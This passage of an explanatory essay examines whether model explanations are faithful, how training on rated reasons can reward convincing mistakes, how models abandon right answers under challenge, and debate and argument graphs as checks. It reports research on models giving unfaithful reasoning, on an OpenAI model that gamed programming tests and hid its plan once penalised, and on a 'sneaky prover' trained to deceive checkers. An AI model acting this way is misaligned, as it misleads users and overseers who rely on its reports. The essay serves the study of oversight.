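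A loss of 12.8 points is harder to attribute to chance, but the difference between companies might have several causes. The researchers set the Claude models to give their most probable output but ran the Gemini and GPT models with more randomness. The order of the fields might matter too. If the answer comes before the justification, only the request for a justification could have harmed the answer, because the model had not yet written the justification. Spinaci and colleagues suggest that writing a justification interferes with choosing an answer, especially when the model has to place words in a text, and that the effect depends on how each company trains its models. They say testing this would require access to the models' internals.

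In the third, smaller experiment, *WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) gave a model 100 guesses to find a secret word, with feedback after each guess on how close it was in meaning. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 62 per cent of 50 puzzles. When told to explain its thinking before each guess, it solved 48 per cent.

That is 31 of the 50 puzzles against 24, and the 95 per cent interval for the first result runs from 48 to 74 per cent. Because the model attempted the same puzzles both times, the strength of the evidence depends on how many results changed. If the model lost seven puzzles and gained none, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2 per cent of the time. If it lost twelve and gained five, the figure would be about 14 per cent. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that explanations always help, but it is weak evidence that they harm.

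McDonald and Emami suggest that the visible explanations duplicated the model's hidden reasoning or conflicted with its training. Reasoning before answering did not always help in this game either. Another model, Qwen 3, solved 36 per cent of the puzzles with reasoning switched off and 12 per cent with it on, partly because it sometimes reasoned until it reached the length limit without guessing.

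The three results may differ because the tasks do. An economics problem has intermediate results that the next step needs, so it helps to write them down. If a model doesn't know who painted an altarpiece, two sentences of justification won't supply the name. The word game rewards a wide search, which an explanation might narrow by committing the model to one idea. These explanations are guesses, and testing them would require giving the same models several kinds of task with the same request. Someone who uses a model for one kind of question should test whether asking for reasons helps there.

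### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even if asking for reasons improves an answer, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for choosing it. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed this kind of bias, only one mentioned it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This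 often changed the answer on some tasks, but on others the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not depended on the written reasoning.

Newer models do better on such tests but still fail many of them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In a similar test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model of an older design, without separate reasoning.

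A model can easily use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. So written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model could not have found the answer without it.

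Some failures are visible without any hints. McDonald and Emami found cases in which a model's reasoning led to one word but the model guessed another. In about 7 per cent of the explanations that Akimitsu's models wrote unasked, the final answer did not follow from the reasoning. The rest might still be unfaithful, since a model can write a consistent argument for an answer it chose for another reason.

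The tests have critics as well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that methods developed for simpler systems do not suit language models. A common method removes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the output changes. But a language model can give different outputs to the same question, and removing even a comma can change the output. The output can also stay the same because the model relies on what it learned in training. For instance, models have continued to classify the mood of a review after researchers removed every word that expressed a mood.

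The last case seems to show a flaw in the explanation more than in the test. If a model's explanation cites the word "dreadful" but the verdict stays the same without it, the explanation is at least incomplete. The other objections are good reasons to repeat each test many times and to compare the result with the effect of changes that should not alter the verdict.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanation of its own output as an argument that people can evaluate, and judging it partly by whether it helps them act. This suits the chemistry reader. If the calculation of 5.1 is sound and she can check it, it doesn't matter whether the model reached the number that way. The approach suits a loan applicant much less well, and Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a bank's language model gives an applicant's two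 defaults as the reason for refusing her, when her postcode was the deciding factor. She might spend months disputing the defaults, and nobody would look at the postcode. The bank could check whether the postcode mattered by running her record several times with different postcodes, which would give better evidence than asking the model why it refused her.

### When training rewards convincing reasons

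A single request for reasons does not change a model's weights, but developers can train a model on how people rate its reasons. This is risky because people can only reward reasons that seem good to them.

Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and raters approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones after reading the explanations. The share of all answers they approve is

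0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80.

Training can raise this figure in either of two ways:

| Change | Answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy rises from 80 to 85% | 82.5% | 92.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers rises from 40 to 60% | 84.0% | 85.7% |

The training rewards a model more for making its mistakes convincing than for making its answers more accurate, even though every rater tries to approve only right answers. Writing a smoother explanation may also be easier than solving a harder problem. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that, after post-training, raters were less likely to keep rejecting a wrong answer once they had read its explanation.

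Penalising bad reasons can cause a similar problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When they trained it with a penalty for such statements, it went on cheating but mostly stopped stating the plan, which had been the best evidence of the cheating.

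Tetlock and Mellers warn that when organisations hold people accountable for their methods, the rules can become a ritual for deflecting criticism, and employees can put their effort into appearing rigorous. For example, if a manager judges reviewers by the number of paragraphs in each refusal, they will learn to write more paragraphs. Rewarding results causes problems too. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year and changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did.

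### Training for reasons that people can check

One way to reduce this danger is to train a model against a checker that is itself learning to detect convincing mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. Legibility here means how easily someone can check whether a solution is right.

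They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A strong language model played two roles as "prover", and a much smaller model was the "verifier". In simplified form, the rewards were:

| Role | What it produces | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | A right solution | The verifier's score if the solution is right, otherwise nothing |
| Sneaky prover | A wrong solution that looks right | The verifier's score if the solution is wrong, otherwise nothing |
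| Verifier | A score for how likely a solution is to be right | Scores that agree with the known answers |

Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, then the provers learn to get high scores from it, and their new solutions become training material for the next verifier. Suppose the verifier gives high scores to anything written in a confident tone, and the sneaky prover learns to use that tone. In the next round, the verifier trains on many confident wrong solutions and learns not to reward the tone. To score well, the helpful prover then has to produce something a wrong solution can't easily imitate, such as steps small enough to check. The method tries to make the verifier accept more right solutions while still accepting few wrong ones.

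During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had little time to check each solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement is encouraging because neither prover had trained on human verdicts. But the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which a developer would have to keep under control.

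Kirchner and colleagues also found a cost. When they trained a model only to get right answers, it became more accurate than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to check. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one model is right 92 per cent of the time and its readers accept 95 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. A more legible model is right 86 per cent of the time, and its readers accept 95 and 20 per cent. Over 1,000 questions:

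| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More accurate | 874 | 48 | 78 |
| More legible | 817 | 28 | 155 |

Readers accept 57 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones from the legible model. It is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That is probably true of a drug dose but not of a quiz. The calculation ignores what readers do after rejecting an answer. If they can easily look up the right answer elsewhere, the legible model has a further advantage.

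Developers can also train a checker without using a sneaky prover. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in mathematical proofs and used another check to confirm that the faults it reported were real. DeepSeek then rewarded a proof-writing model for proofs that passed and for assessing its own proofs accurately. This addresses the problem that a model rewarded for final answers can reach the right answer by a bad argument.

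Another possible way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to train one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The second model would need more than an instruction to write clearly, because in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, changing only the style of explanations made them less verifiable on grade-school problems. The rewritten solution would not be a record of how the first model found the answer, though that doesn't matter for a proof.

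All these methods need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones during training. Mathematics has known answers, and programmers can run their code, but a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If the bank rewarded a model for writing refusal letters that applicants stopped disputing, it would be training a sneaky prover without a verifier, because the model would be rewarded for ending disputes whether or not the refusals were right.

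## Whether challenging an output makes it better

A reader who distrusts a model's answer can object to it. The chemistry reader's objection may lead the model to correct a pH of 7 to 5.1, but if the model has already given the correct value, the same objection may lead it to change 5.1 to 7. Whether challenges improve answers overall depends on how often each happens.

### The arithmetic of a challenge

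Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right before anyone challenges them. The abandonment rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that the model gives up when challenged, and the correction rate, *g*, is the share of wrong answers that it puts right. If a user challenges every answer, the accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*.

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers. If it abandons 15 per cent of its right ones, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74. If it abandons only 5 per cent, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. Challenges break even when the model loses as many right answers as it gains, so that *af* = (1 − *a*)*g*, or

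*f* = *g*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*.

Here the break-even abandonment rate is 7.5 per cent, which is low because the model gives four right answers for every wrong one. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and has the same correction rate, the break-even rate is only 1.6 per cent. So as models become more accurate, challenging every output is more likely to do harm, unless they also become much less likely to abandon right answers.

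A reader can see that an answer has changed after a challenge, but not whether it has improved. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and corrects 60 of the wrong ones when challenged. If its abandonment rate is 15 per cent, it also gives up 120 right answers. If we ignore wrong answers that turn into other wrong answers, two-thirds of the changed answers were right to begin with, so the reader should keep the first version. With an abandonment rate of 5 per cent, the model gives up only 40 right answers, and the reader should take the second version. An answer that survives a challenge is only slightly more likely to be right than before. At the higher abandonment rate, 680 of the 820 unchanged answers are right, or 83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before the challenge.

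Sensible readers don't challenge every answer, though. Suppose a reader disputes 10 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 80 of each. Even at the higher abandonment rate, the model loses 12 right answers and gains 24, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 81.2 per cent. Because the reader is four times as likely to dispute a wrong answer, the break-even abandonment rate is four times as high, at 30 per cent. A reader who can partly tell right answers from wrong ones can therefore get some benefit from challenging even a model that abandons right answers too easily.

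### Asking a model to reconsider

The mildest challenge is a request to look again, with no new evidence. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried this on 29 open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Two of the results had the same correction rate but opposite outcomes:

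| Model and task | Right at first | Abandonment rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

The smaller model gave up right answers at more than three times the rate of the larger one, but it still improved a great deal because it had few right answers to begin with.

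But the starting figure of 17.4 per cent is suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B can solve most problems of this type when it writes out its working, so it probably had too little room to do so on its first attempt, and the "revision" may have been its first proper attempt. Zhang also warns that the models ran under different settings. In a more controlled comparison, 11 models reconsidered the same answers to reading questions under five instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral wording least. When the wording pushed models to switch, they lost more right answers than they gained.

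### Objections without reasons

Users often object without saying what is wrong. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the objection itself from any answer the user proposes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways:

| The user's next message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Accuracy afterwards |
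|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Objects without proposing an answer | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

The empty objection halved the model's accuracy, with an abandonment rate of 60 per cent and a correction rate of 15. Giving the right answer corrected 80 per cent of the mistakes, but a user who already knows the right answer has little need of the model. (Tran attributes most of the 15 losses in the last row to faults in the automatic marking.)

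Adding evidence is a more realistic remedy. Tran took questions that four models had got wrong twice and added one sentence from documents about each question. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of the mistakes, while the best-ranked one without it corrected 2 to 12 per cent. When Tran added sentences without the answer to questions that the models had got right, 22 to 70 per cent of the answers became wrong. A user who pastes in a vaguely relevant web page may therefore do more harm than good.

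Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that empty objections could help. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited how much the model could write before giving its final answer:

| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Abandonment rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
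| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

Longer replies greatly increased the correction rate and had much less effect on the abandonment rate. The loss for OLMo-2 could easily be chance.

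Tran found that an empty objection corrects few mistakes, while Lee found that it can correct over 40 per cent of them. Question format accounts for part of the difference. When a question has four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer will be right a third of the time, whereas a random change to a trivia answer will almost never be right. But random switching could correct at most about 33 per cent of Lee's wrong answers, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

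A better explanation is that Lee's models had their first chance to reason when they replied to the objection, because Lee had read off their first answer as a single letter. Tran's models gave short answers throughout, and reasoning would not have helped much with trivia, since a model cannot work out a name it doesn't know. Tran also says the experiment does not rule out that models could correct their answers by reconsidering them step by step. The two results are compatible if a challenge corrects mistakes when it adds something new, such as evidence or a chance to reason, and mainly makes answers less stable when it expresses only doubt.

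This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and questions. Lee also reports no comparison with a user who asks for the working without expressing doubt. That request might produce the same gain while causing the model to abandon fewer right answers, since asking for an explanation often improves answers to problems that need calculation. Researchers could test this by letting a model work through each problem fully the first time, then comparing how it responds to an objection and to a neutral request to check, with the same length allowed for both replies.

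Lee's experiment also shows that a concession is a poor sign of a changed answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned fewer than 20 per cent of its correct answers.

Developers cannot solve the problem just by making models less likely to change their answers. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. In a test without written reasoning, this cut the abandonment rate from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy stayed the same. If the test had counted only abandoned answers, the change would have looked like a complete success.

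### Objections with reasons

Giving reasons should help, because a model can then judge the objection on its merits. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions where two models disagreed, presenting one model's answer to the other as a user's rebuttal. About half of the challenged answers were right, and when one was wrong, the rebuttal always argued for the right answer.

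The first two columns of figures below are averages across the models. The last two apply the break-even arithmetic, first to an even mix of right and wrong answers and then to a model that is right 80 per cent of the time:

| What the model saw | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change if 50% were right | Change if 80% were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | +10.6 points | −22.9 points |
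| Rebuttal with part of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | +8.8 points | −17.1 points |
| Rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | +7.7 points | −6.8 points |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | +8.6 points | −42.0 points |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | +12.3 points | −13.7 points |

Kim and Khashabi conclude that rebuttals with more reasoning lead to better outcomes. They measure this by subtracting the abandonment rate from the correction rate, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For a model that is usually right, the ranking of rebuttals reverses, and one with full reasoning does over three times as much damage as one that gives only an answer. This calculation assumes that users challenge every right answer with a rebuttal as good as those in the experiment. Real users will less often have a plausible argument against a right answer, so the true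 harm should be smaller.

The models did respond to the quality of the reasoning. When another language model scored the arguments, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher on average than the answers they replaced, and those that failed scored clearly lower. But the models also responded to tone. A casual "The answer should be C" was far more effective than a formal request to assess the same answer, though neither gave a reason.

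For the last row of the table, Kim and Khashabi showed the model its own answer and the rival one together and asked which was more accurate, instead of presenting the rival as a user's objection. The models then abandoned fewer right answers and achieved the best overall result on the balanced questions. The chemistry reader could take the same precaution by opening a new conversation, pasting in both calculations, and asking which is correct.

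*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody deliberately argues for a falsehood, which the evidence above does not show. Models wrote arguments for wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a separate session, a model that had answered the question correctly saw one of these arguments and answered again. Seven models abandoned between 17.5 per cent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1, the only closed commercial model in the test, abandoned 23.4 per cent.

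Even at GPT-5.1's abandonment rate, accuracy would fall substantially if every answer faced such an argument. A model that started at 90 per cent accuracy would keep 0.9 × 0.766 = 69 per cent. Even if it also corrected every answer it had initially got wrong, it would reach only 79 per cent. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether arguments for the right option correct wrong answers, so their results give only the abandonment rate. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the models easier to mislead.

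The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments overturned 48 per cent of right answers and ten-sentence ones 50 per cent. The subject of the question mattered more. The share of right answers abandoned ranged from 21 per cent in elementary mathematics to 81 per cent in moral disputes. A model can check a sum, but a moral question may have a reasonable case on the other side, and some of the "right" answers may be open to dispute.

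Good evidence doesn't fully protect a model's correct answers from user pressure. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which models had all the evidence they needed to answer. When a user insisted on a different answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and by 12.6 for gpt-oss. Without this pressure, gpt-oss had answered 468 of the questions correctly. It lost 67 of those right answers under pressure, replacing 34 with a refusal to answer and only 19 with the user's answer. The abandonment rate counts both refusals and confident mistakes, though a refusal is probably less harmful.

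### Pressure without a speaker

Researchers often call this behaviour sycophancy or conformity, as if the model were giving way to a person. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether a person needs to be there at all. Six small open models answered a question, saw some inserted text, and answered again. In the main conditions the text repeated one wrong answer six times, and only the supposed source varied:

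| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---:|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from nobody in particular | 66.5% |
| The same answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from the sentence "The answer is B" with no speaker named. Attributing it to experts raised the effect by 13 points, while attributing it to "Person 1" and so on lowered it by 9. An answer that was not on the list overturned only 15.2 per cent of right answers, so the models needed a genuine option to move to. Some of the effect was instability, because even when the six lines gave the *right* answer, the models abandoned it in a quarter of the cases where they had chosen it themselves.

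A researcher who claims that a model defers to people therefore needs a control that presents the same answer, in the same place and the same number of times, without attributing it to anyone. Hu and Qu recommend reporting how often the model changes its answer when it is simply asked again, when it sees the other answer with no source, and when it sees that answer with a source. The social effect is the difference between the last two rates. Kim and Khashabi's test of casual rebuttals lacks this control, so the high rates at which models abandoned their answers don't show how much the models were deferring to a user.

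Training a model to keep its answer when users object may not stop it from adopting a wrong answer it reads in a document. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference overturned 80.4 per cent of right answers, about as many as the expert panel did. A wrong answer presented as a corrupted log still overturned 67.7 per cent.

The position of the text also matters. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it almost never got wrong and added a note with a wrong answer. A note that gave only the answer caused the most errors when it came just after the answer options, with an error rate of 22 per cent. A note that also gave a false argument caused the most errors when it came before the question, with an error rate of 67 per cent. Reading the false argument first may affect how the model works through the question, though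 Ni's experiment does not establish the mechanism.

Ni also found that a wrong note was less likely to overturn a right answer if the conversation already contained the model's worked solution, whether the solution appeared as the model's own or as another participant's. But worked solutions also made mistakes harder to correct. A bare note with the right answer corrected 80 per cent of wrong answers when no solution preceded it and only 23 per cent when one did. So a user who asks for the working first makes the model more likely to keep its answer, whether it is right or wrong.

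These rates vary greatly between models. Ni cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but less than 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Most of the experiments described here used small open models, so their figures should not be applied to the strongest commercial models of late 2026 without testing.

### Debate before a judge

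Instead of leaving challenges to the user, a developer can have another model make them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training models through debate:

1. Two copies of a model receive a question and defend opposing answers.
2. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge who knows less than they do picks a winner.
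4. Training rewards the winner.

Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater can point out one false step in a long argument, so the judge needs to check only that step. Debate fails if a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, or if the judge prefers the better speaker.

Two experiments in 2024 gave the idea some support. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Model judges chose the correct answer from two options 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges who had no help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. These verified quotations, even without the arguments, might have accounted for much of the gain.

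Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer it had been assigned, whether right or wrong. But when judges had all the text the debaters had, they did not consistently do better after a debate than when answering alone. This resembles Tran's result, in which a sentence corrected mistakes mainly when it contained the missing answer.

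Later results are mixed. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, published the same year by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, reported that groups of models sometimes became less accurate when they discussed a question without a judge, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kraidia and colleagues in which one hostile participant substantially reduced a group's accuracy.

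Nikeghbal and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge is crucial. When models received wrong arguments written by other models, which model was challenged explained 77 per cent of the variation in how often right answers were abandoned, and which model wrote the argument explained 12 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 99 per cent of its right answers, so it would be nearly useless as a judge if it responded to debaters similarly. The models that were hardest to mislead also tended to write the most effective false arguments, which is a difficulty for debate because it relies on weak judges assessing strong debaters. However, nobody in the experiment defended the right answer, and the chance to reply is the main thing debate adds.

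To find out whether debate works for a given judge, a developer should compare it with three simpler arrangements: the judge alone, the judge with the same evidence but no argument, and a vote among several independent answers. Comparing debate only with a single persuasive adviser is too easy a test, because an adviser who argues for a wrong answer half the time may leave the judge worse off than having no adviser.

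### Challenges that work by a stated rule

Some systems, unlike language models, have a published rule for how much an objection should count. Quantitative argumentation, for example, represents a decision as a graph of arguments. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. Arrows show which arguments support or attack others, and a formula uses the base scores and arrows to calculate final strengths.

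Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe several such formulas, including one called DF-QuAD. It first compares the attackers with the supporters:

*d* = product of (1 − strength) over the attackers − product of (1 − strength) over the supporters.

If a claim has no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding product is 1. If *d* is positive, the claim's score rises from its base score *b* to *b* + (1 − *b*)*d*. If *d* is negative, the score falls to *b* + *bd*. The result always stays between 0 and 1.

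Suppose a bank gives a base score of 0.5 to the claim that an applicant will repay a loan. Her stable job supports the claim with strength 0.8, and her two defaults attack it with strength 0.6. Then *d* = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, and the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Now suppose the bank learns that her contract ends in two months and cuts the strength of the job argument to 0.3. Then *d* = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the claim's final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. If the bank lends at 0.5 or above, learning about the contract changes its decision from approval to refusal.

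The applicant can challenge the result by adding an argument of her own. She says that an illness caused the defaults, and the bank gives this argument a strength of 0.5. It attacks the defaults argument, which falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The possible outcomes are:

| Strength of the job argument | Strength of the defaults argument | Claim that she will repay | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
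| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Lend |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Lend |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Lend |

She could also accept that the defaults happened but dispute their relevance. Yin and colleagues give each arrow a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument at its start before that argument affects the next one. If the bank halved the weight of the arrow from the defaults to the claim, the effect would be the same as halving the strength of the defaults argument.

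Such a system behaves very differently from the language models in the experiments. An objection with no content has strength 0 and changes nothing, however often or rudely someone makes it. If the graph has no loops and an attacking argument affects the claim only directly, strengthening that argument can never make the claim stronger. When a challenge fails, the applicant can see which number caused the failure.

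DF-QuAD shares one weakness with them. If somebody enters the job argument twice, the supporters' product falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.68 without any new evidence. People have to remove duplicates because the formula treats every argument as separate.

Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer developed Algocate, an early program for structured challenges, around 2021 and tried it out on credit decisions. A user could state why a decision should have been different, and the program looked for evidence that an independent norm supported either the decision or the user. As with the graphs, users had to give grounds for a challenge, so they could not win merely by insisting.

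The first objection to argument graphs is that somebody has to set the scores. If the bank had started the claim at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the original arguments would have given 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the bank would have refused the applicant. Yin and colleagues present a method that searches for weights that produce whatever final strength a user wants. This is reasonable for film recommendations, one of their examples, because a viewer can decide for herself whether acting matters more than themes. For loans, it would let a bank or an applicant choose the decision and work backwards to the weights. The bank should therefore fix its scores and weights before it sees the case, or fit them to past repayments. Fitting them would make the graph a small credit model, which the bank could test for reliability like any other.

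Another objection is that the graph may not contain the real grounds for the output. If the bank uses a neural network to refuse the applicant and draws the graph afterwards, she may defeat every argument in it without changing the network's score. Calculating the decision from the graph avoids this problem, but the scores in the graph may still be opaque. Yin and colleagues mention a system by Freedman and colleagues that uses argument graphs to check claims with a language model. If a language model supplies a score of 0.8, the reader can see how that score affects the result but not why the model gave 0.8 rather than 0.4.

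A graph can also be completely accurate and still useless to an applicant. Yin and colleagues note that some neural networks are argument graphs in the mathematical sense, with each neuron as an argument and each connection as support or attack. Such a graph leaves nothing out, but nobody can dispute an argument called "neuron 417" without knowing what that neuron represents.

A stated rule also does not guarantee that challenges make decisions more accurate. Yin and colleagues tested their method on artificial graphs and counted it as successful if it reached the desired strength, whether or not the resulting output was right. To find out whether an argument graph improves lending, a bank would have to record its decisions before and after each challenge, lend to some of the applicants whose decisions changed, and see who repays.
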